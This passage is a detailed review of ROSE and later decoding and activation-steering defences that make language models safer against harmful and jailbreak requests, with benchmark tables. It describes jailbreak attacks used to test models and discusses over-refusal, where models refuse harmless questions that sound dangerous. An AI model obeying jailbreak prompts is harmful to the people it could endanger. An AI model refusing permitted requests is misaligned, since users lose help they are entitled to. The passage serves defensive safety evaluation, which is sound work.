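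These results matter most for Qwen and InternLM. Zhong's group concluded that ROSE also benefits models with RLHF, but for these two families it showed only that they choose slightly better options with ROSE, not that they refuse dangerous requests more often. Qwen was already at 97%, so the two families may have had little room to improve on ordinary harmful questions.

### Against other methods

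The paper compares ROSE with two other methods that need no safety training, using Alpaca-7B on DangerousQA, Do-Not-Answer and CValues. One is self-correction, which relies on prompting alone. The other is Li's original contrastive decoding, with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama as the amateur model. Zhong's group fine-tuned TinyLlama on the same data as Alpaca. ROSE beat both methods by a large margin on all three tests.

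Contrastive decoding was a weak baseline because a small Alpaca is less capable than a large one but not necessarily more harmful. Subtracting the small model's predictions therefore doesn't particularly push the larger model towards refusal. DExperts, which uses a toxic anti-expert, would have been a harder test, but the paper doesn't include it.

Zhong and colleagues compared ROSE with safety training on CValues, using four 7B models built on Llama 2:

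| Model | Training after pretraining | Regular decoding | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | None | 56.48 | 63.03 |
| Alpaca | Instruction tuning | 68.81 | 72.49 |
| Safety-LLaMA | The same instruction tuning plus safety examples | 72.55 | 74.53 |
| Llama 2 chat | Meta's instruction tuning plus RLHF | 75.82 | 79.56 |

Alpaca with ROSE scored 72.49 on CValues, almost matching the safety-tuned Safety-LLaMA without ROSE. ROSE achieved this without any training, though the team had also used CValues to choose the contrast weight. Llama 2 chat scored 3.3 points higher with regular decoding, but RLHF alone may not explain the difference, because Meta also used different instruction data. ROSE raised the scores of the safety-trained models too, which supports the authors' view that developers can combine it with safety training.

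The paper also tests ROSE on written answers from Safety-LLaMA and Llama 2 chat under attack. Both models already refuse most plain harmful questions, so the team placed a widely used jailbreak prompt, a text written to make a model ignore its safety training, before every question from DangerousQA and Do-Not-Answer. The judge preferred ROSE's answers to the regular ones for both models. This is the paper's only evidence on written answers from a model with RLHF, and it is fairly limited. The team used a single fixed jailbreak prompt, and an attacker who knew about ROSE could look for one that works against it. The paper also reports only a win rate, which doesn't measure the share of attacks ROSE blocked.

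### Did helpfulness suffer?

Zhong's group reported that ROSE preserved general ability and even improved it. Their evidence is four pairs of scores. However, Hu, Huang and colleagues write in *CARE* that contrastive decoding often forces a severe trade-off between safety and response quality.

| Model | Test | Regular decoding | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | MMLU | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | MMLU | 43.8 | 43.9 |
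| Alpaca-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.27 | 43.23 |
| Vicuna-7B | AlpacaEval | 48.20 | 52.80 |

The MMLU scores are effectively unchanged; a difference of 0.2 points is about 28 of the 14,042 questions. They show that the subtraction doesn't stop a model from choosing the right option, but they are weak evidence of how it affects long answers, in which the model chooses hundreds of tokens in a row.

AlpacaEval does test written answers, so it is the more important result. A judge model compares two answers to an ordinary instruction and picks the better one. The gains of 5.96 and 4.60 points are fairly large, but it isn't clear what they measure. The paper describes its win rates as comparisons between ROSE and the baseline, but Vicuna's two numbers add up to 101, and the win rates of two methods compared with each other can't total more than 100. The judge probably compared each method with the same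 third system, as AlpacaEval normally does, but the paper doesn't name one. Without knowing that system, readers can tell that ROSE did better than regular decoding but not how good its answers were.

The authors suggest that ROSE improves ordinary answers because the reverse prompt also brings out unhelpful answers. This is plausible, since Kim's group had seen similar gains on harmless tasks. But these tests covered only two 7B models, neither trained with RLHF. If a model already gives good answers, the subtraction may improve them less and could harm them more.

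### Over-refusal and model size

A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on all the written safety tests in the paper. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to detect models that refuse safe questions. It consists mainly of 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), that resemble dangerous ones. It also has 200 unsafe questions for contrast, which Röttger and colleagues say are not a comprehensive test of safety.

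Zhong and colleagues list both the safe and unsafe questions from XSTest among their datasets but report results only for the unsafe ones. They already had a judge prompt for classifying refusals, so testing the safe questions would have required only 250 more answers per model and decoding method. Without those results, the paper doesn't show how much of ROSE's safety gain comes from recognising harmful requests and how much from refusing more requests that sound dangerous, whether or not they are harmful.

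ROSE could well make models refuse more safe questions, because it pushes a model further in the direction of its safe prompt. Röttger's group had already tested the prompt ROSE uses, which is the original Llama 2 system prompt. With it, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions, compared with 14% without it. Meta then stopped recommending the prompt, partly in response to this finding. Alpaca had much less safety training and might react less strongly, but Röttger's group saw the same effect in a Mistral model that originally refused almost nothing. A different safety prompt raised that model's full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%.

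The AlpacaEval results suggest that ROSE doesn't make models refuse many ordinary requests, because a model that did would have lost more comparisons. But AlpacaEval measures how well models follow general instructions and doesn't single out harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the results don't show how often models using ROSE refuse those questions.

The paper lists two limitations, the extra computation needed to run the model twice and the lack of tests on models above 20 billion parameters, which the authors attribute to a limited computing budget. It doesn't list over-refusal. The authors still expected ROSE to work on much larger models, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their results show no clear trend with model size. Alpaca-13B gained more than Alpaca-7B on two of the three written tests, but Qwen-chat-14B, which started with the highest SafetyBench scores, gained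 the least of the ten models on that benchmark, at 0.4 points in each language.

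## Independent tests and later methods, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, four months after ROSE appeared, Zhao and colleagues released Adversarial Contrastive Decoding. It uses ROSE's formula, z − αz⁻, but with two learned prompts instead of hand-written ones. Each is a soft prompt, a series of vectors placed before the question in place of the words of a system prompt. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's parameters, and takes less than three minutes per model. Zhang and colleagues published the final version at the AAAI conference in 2026.

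### Learning both prompts

For the small training set, ChatGPT wrote 100 safe and 100 harmful instructions. An uncensored Llama 2 model then answered each one once under a safe prompt, once under an opposite prompt and once without a system prompt. ChatGPT labelled each of the 600 answers as a refusal or an acceptance.

The safe soft prompt starts from a hand-written one, and training minimises the sum of three terms:

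- −log p(y), averaged over refusals of harmful instructions
- −log(1 − p(y)), averaged over compliant answers to harmful instructions
- −log p(y), averaged over answers to safe instructions

Here p(y) is the probability the model gives to each token of the recorded answer, with the soft prompt in front. The first term makes refusals more likely, the second makes compliance less likely, and the third keeps the model answering harmless requests. For the harmful soft prompt, refusals and compliant answers swap places in the first two terms, and the third stays the same.

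The third term may matter a good deal for answer quality. It pushes the model towards the same answers to harmless instructions under both prompts, so the subtraction should seldom change the greedy choice for those instructions. ROSE has no such safeguard, because its reverse prompt instructs the model to give unhelpful and dishonest answers to every question.

One of the baselines differs from ROSE only in prompt wording. It subtracts the logits from a hand-written opposite prompt, for a "helpless, threatful and harmful assistant", with greedy decoding and α = 0.5. Across the seven models and five question sets, subtracting the opposite prompt raised the share of harmless answers from 71.4% with the safe prompt alone to 84.4%. Subtracting a null prompt raised it to 85.4%, and using the learned pair of prompts raised it to 92.4%.

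The 13-point gain for the opposite prompt is good independent evidence that ROSE's formula makes written answers safer. Weak models benefited most. The uncensored Llama 2 model gained 34 points, while Vicuna-13B gained 5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct less than 4. Models with RLHF had almost no room to improve. On three of the question sets, Llama 2 chat and Llama 3 Instruct already gave 98% to 100% harmless answers under ordinary decoding, and the learned prompts brought both to 100%.

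### The null prompt does well after all

In the ROSE paper's own comparison, the null prompt was the worst prompt to subtract, and its average score was lower than regular decoding's. In this test, it did slightly better than the opposite prompt. The one-point difference could be chance, even with 3,500 answers per method, and each did better on some models. Both clearly beat the safe prompt alone.

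The most likely reason for the conflict is that Zhong and colleagues compared reverse prompts only on multiple-choice tests, where the safe prompt had little effect to amplify. The later experiments are more relevant because they used written answers to harmful questions, which ROSE is mainly meant to make safer. They suggest that much of ROSE's benefit comes from amplifying the safe prompt, and that the reverse prompt's harmful wording adds little.

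An ablation on the two uncensored models supports this. Zhao and colleagues exchanged learned and hand-written prompts on three of the question sets. Averaged over both models and all three sets, the percentages of harmless answers are:

| Safe prompt | Null prompt subtracted | Hand-written opposite subtracted | Learned harmful prompt subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.3 | 84.2 | 87.0 |
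| Learned | 88.3 | 92.8 | 97.0 |

With the hand-written safe prompt, subtracting a learned harmful prompt scored about 3 points higher than subtracting the hand-written opposite, but still lower than subtracting a null prompt. Replacing the hand-written safe prompt with a learned one added about 9 points when the hand-written opposite was subtracted. With a learned safe prompt, subtracting a harmful prompt worked better than subtracting a null one, so the harmful prompt's content has some effect.

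The team also subtracted the model's scores under the learned harmful prompt from its scores with no system prompt. Only 10% to 23% of the answers were harmless. Zhang and colleagues say both runs are unsafe, so there is little contrast between them. For example, if "Sure" leads "Sorry" by 3 points without a prompt and by 4 under the harmful one, subtracting half of the second lead still leaves "Sure" ahead by 1. The experiment shows that subtraction can't replace a safe prompt. It's unclear whether the subtraction helped or hurt, because the paper plots the harmless rate for the unprompted model without giving a number and describes it only as relatively low.

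The experiments also give some support to ROSE's contrast weight of 0.5. With the learned prompts, safety rose and then fell as the weight α increased, and the team recommends 0.4 or 0.5.

The learned prompts preserved general ability fairly well. On 100 AlpacaEval instructions, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 13% to 20% for the uncensored Llama 2 model and from 12% to 14% for the uncensored Llama 3 model, but fell from 29% to 26% for Guanaco-7B. The team didn't run this test with the opposite prompt, so the result doesn't show how ROSE affects general ability. It does show that unconstrained subtraction at α = 0.5 doesn't necessarily ruin a model's answers.

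### ROSE on newer models

In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave ROSE a much harder test, comparing it with their own defence on three models with much more safety training than Alpaca. They used seven jailbreak attacks: AIM, AutoDAN, Cipher, GCG, Jailbroken, Multilingual and ReNeLLM. GPT-4o judged the answers. To measure over-refusal, they used the 250 safe questions of XSTest, which the ROSE paper had left out of its results, and OKTest, which has 300 harmless questions containing sensitive words. To measure usefulness, they compared each defended model with its undefended self on AlpacaEval, so 50% means no change.

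In November 2026, Dang, Zhang and colleagues published the same comparison in *TERM* with their own defence added. The table gives their figures as percentages, with defence success averaged over the seven attacks.

| Model | Defence success, undefended | Defence success, ROSE | Over-refusal, undefended | Over-refusal, ROSE | AlpacaEval win rate, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 79.9 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 2.8 |
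| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3 | 50.9 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 2.0 |

The two papers should count as one measurement. Dang and colleagues don't say that they reused the earlier figures, but ROSE's scores match for each attack on all three models, and two separate runs would be very unlikely to produce that match. The few differences look like corrections. For example, AdaSteer's table gives undefended Llama a score of 67 against Multilingual, but the table's average is correct only if that score is 22, as in the later paper. The XSTest and OKTest columns are also swapped between the two papers.

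ROSE more than doubled Llama's defence success rate and improved it against every attack. Gemma's rate increased by 21 points, but much of that gain came from ReNeLLM, against which the rate went from 27% to 87%. Against AIM, Gemma's rate went only from 6% to 7%. Qwen hardly benefited, and it did slightly worse with ROSE against three of the seven attacks. A developer therefore can't predict from one model how well ROSE will protect another.

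These are probably real refusals rather than harmless nonsense. AdaSteer's judge checked whether an answer explicitly rejected the request, so a garbled reply shouldn't count as a successful defence.

Over-refusal rose by about 4 points on Llama and Gemma and fell by 2 on Qwen. The increases were smaller than Röttger and colleagues' results with the Llama 2 system prompt might have suggested. But the test's judge counted any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant.

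Answers generated with ROSE seem to have been very poor. GPT-4o almost never preferred them to the undefended model's, whereas Zhong and colleagues had reported AlpacaEval gains for Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B. Refusals can't explain the low win rates, because Qwen with ROSE refused only 3% of the harmless questions chosen to trigger refusals, yet had the lowest win rate of the three models.

### Why did answer quality collapse?

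AdaSteer gives no cause and doesn't report the α, reverse prompt or length limit used for ROSE. It reports varying the settings of two rival defences, neither of them ROSE, to study the trade-offs.

Their settings do rule out the extra randomness that ROSE adds to sampled text, because all their experiments used greedy decoding.

A more plausible explanation is that the subtraction itself damages the output. ROSE has no plausibility constraint to exclude unlikely tokens, and one out-of-place token can spoil the text that follows. A refusal needs only a few sensible words, while a good answer to an ordinary instruction may need hundreds. The method could therefore block attacks and still score poorly on AlpacaEval.

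Hu and colleagues saw this kind of damage on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the same three models. They subtracted the logits of an uncensored version of the model given an unsafe system prompt. As α went from 0 to 1, the harmful response rate fell from 12.3% to 6.6%, but the quality score on answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero. At α = 1 the formula cancels whatever the two runs agree on, so this collapse is unsurprising and doesn't prove that α = 0.5 would have the same effect.

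They then applied the same subtraction only when a separate guard model, checking the text as it was generated, found something unsafe. The system then deleted the last 40 tokens and regenerated them with the subtraction switched on. At α = 1, overall quality was now 49.6, and the harmful response rate fell further, to 4.6%. Most of the earlier loss of quality had evidently come from changing answers that were already safe.

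The collapse isn't inevitable, because the learned prompts used the same formula, α = 0.5 and greedy decoding, and answers stayed about as good as before. Those tests used older or more weakly trained models, and prompts trained to agree on harmless requests. Either difference could help explain the better result, as could the contrast weight if AdaSteer used one well above 0.5.

A short length limit would also fit the pattern, because a refusal is still recognisable when cut off, while a long answer is left incomplete. Dang and colleagues state that every defence had the same generation budget, but this rules out the explanation only if they ran ROSE themselves.

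The code may also be at fault. Self-CD, the only other method in the comparison that contrasts two runs, had win rates of 2.3%, 1.0% and 1.8%. The five defences that change the model's internal activations all scored between 37.7% and 50.3%. If ROSE and Self-CD shared an implementation, one mistake could have lowered both methods' scores. Alternatively, both may have suffered from the same weakness in unconstrained subtraction.

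Self-CD's other results in the AdaSteer comparison strengthen the suspicion of a mistake. Self-CD is meant to reduce over-refusal, but it slightly increased over-refusal on Llama and Gemma. On Gemma, refusals of XSTest's safe questions rose from 16.8% to 17.2%. When Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested Self-CD on the same Gemma model in *Please refuse to answer me!*, those refusals fell from 17.6% to 11.2%. On OKTest, refusals rose slightly in both tests.

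The available evidence is not enough to tell whether the implementation was faulty or the subtraction itself caused the damage. Rerunning ROSE with its published prompt and α = 0.5, once with a plausibility constraint and once without, would do much to settle the question.

ROSE is slow because it runs the model twice per token. On Llama-3.1-8B, Dang and colleagues measured 45.0 tokens per second for their defence, which is 94.3% of the undefended model's speed. ROSE and Self-CD were both slower, though the paper shows ROSE's exact speed only in a chart.

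### Pushing towards refusal or away from it

Shi and colleagues released Self-CD (self-contrastive decoding) in January 2024, a month before ROSE. Self-CD runs the model with and without an emphasis on safety in the prompt to find which tokens the emphasis favours, such as "Sorry", and then makes those tokens less likely. ROSE uses a similar contrast to make them more likely.

Qi and colleagues argue that both designs are flawed because each pushes the model in the same direction on every question. In their test, Self-CD cut Llama 3's refusals of harmless questions from 32.6% to 19.9%, but it also cut refusals of malicious requests from 99.3% to 91.5%. On Gemma 2 and Qwen3, refusals of malicious requests fell by 5 to 6 points. ROSE has the opposite problem on Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, where it blocks more attacks but refuses more harmless questions. On Qwen2.5, ROSE improved both measures a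 little, which fits their argument less well.

Their own method, adaptive contrastive decoding, chooses a direction at each step. It runs the model once without a system prompt and once under the prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" With z for the plain run's logits, z* for the refusing run's logits and p* for its probabilities, the score of a token is

p*(v) ± α · softmax(z* − z)(v), with α = 4.5

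The second part is largest for tokens that the refusing prompt makes more likely. The method adds it if the plain run has the same top token as the refusing run and is at least 90% as confident in it, and subtracts it otherwise. This pushes a model towards refusal when it would refuse a malicious request anyway, and towards answering when it is unsure about a harmless one. The method also has a mild plausibility constraint and changes only the first few tokens of the answer.

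Llama 3's refusal rate fell to 16.6% on harmless questions, lower than with Self-CD, and stayed at 99.1% on malicious requests. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 also refused fewer harmless questions and slightly more malicious requests than by default.

But Qi and colleagues' method depends on the model's own judgement. If a model would confidently answer a harmful request, the plain run and the refusing run disagree, and the rule pushes the model towards answering. They tested three models that already refused more than 99% of malicious requests. With a weakly trained model like Alpaca, the kind that gained most from ROSE, their method could make harmful answers more likely.

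### Steering the model's internal activations

AdaSteer also adapts to the question, but it changes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer, instead of the logits. Zhao, Guo and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that a model refused, then subtracted the average for harmful requests that it answered. The difference is a direction in activation space that leads towards refusal. They similarly compared harmless and harmful requests that the model had answered to get a direction that separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

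For each new question, AdaSteer measures where the activations lie along both directions, then sets how strongly to push towards refusal and towards compliance. Finding the directions took only 15 answered harmful requests for Llama, 13 for Qwen and 5 for Gemma, with equal numbers of the other kinds of example.

AdaSteer's defence success rates were 91.9% on Llama, 91.7% on Qwen and 85.9% on Gemma, far above ROSE's. Its AlpacaEval win rates were between 48% and 50%, so its answers to ordinary instructions were barely worse. Over-refusal fell on Llama and Gemma but rose from 5.0% to 8.9% on Qwen. The comparison somewhat favours AdaSteer because it was tuned on four other jailbreak prompts and on harmless questions that models tend to refuse.

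TERM also changes activations, but without a predefined direction. It compares how widely the model spreads its attention while writing with how widely it did while reading the prompt. If the spread grows, TERM weakens or reverses part of one layer's contribution. Dang and colleagues report defence success rates of 97.0%, 98.4% and 89.3% on the same three models, with less over-refusal than any of the other defences. TERM also has a drawback, as accuracy on school maths problems fell by 2.7 points on Llama and 3.8 on Qwen.

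Some newer models already block most attacks, so such defences can add little. Without any defence, Qwen3.5-9B had a block rate of 94.6% across the seven attacks, and Llama-3.2-3B had a rate of 95.0%. TERM raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate by only one percentage point. Other models remain vulnerable: Qwen3-8B blocked 66.7% and Gemma-3-4B only 42.7%. Dang and colleagues tested these models only with and without TERM, so the results don't show what ROSE would add.
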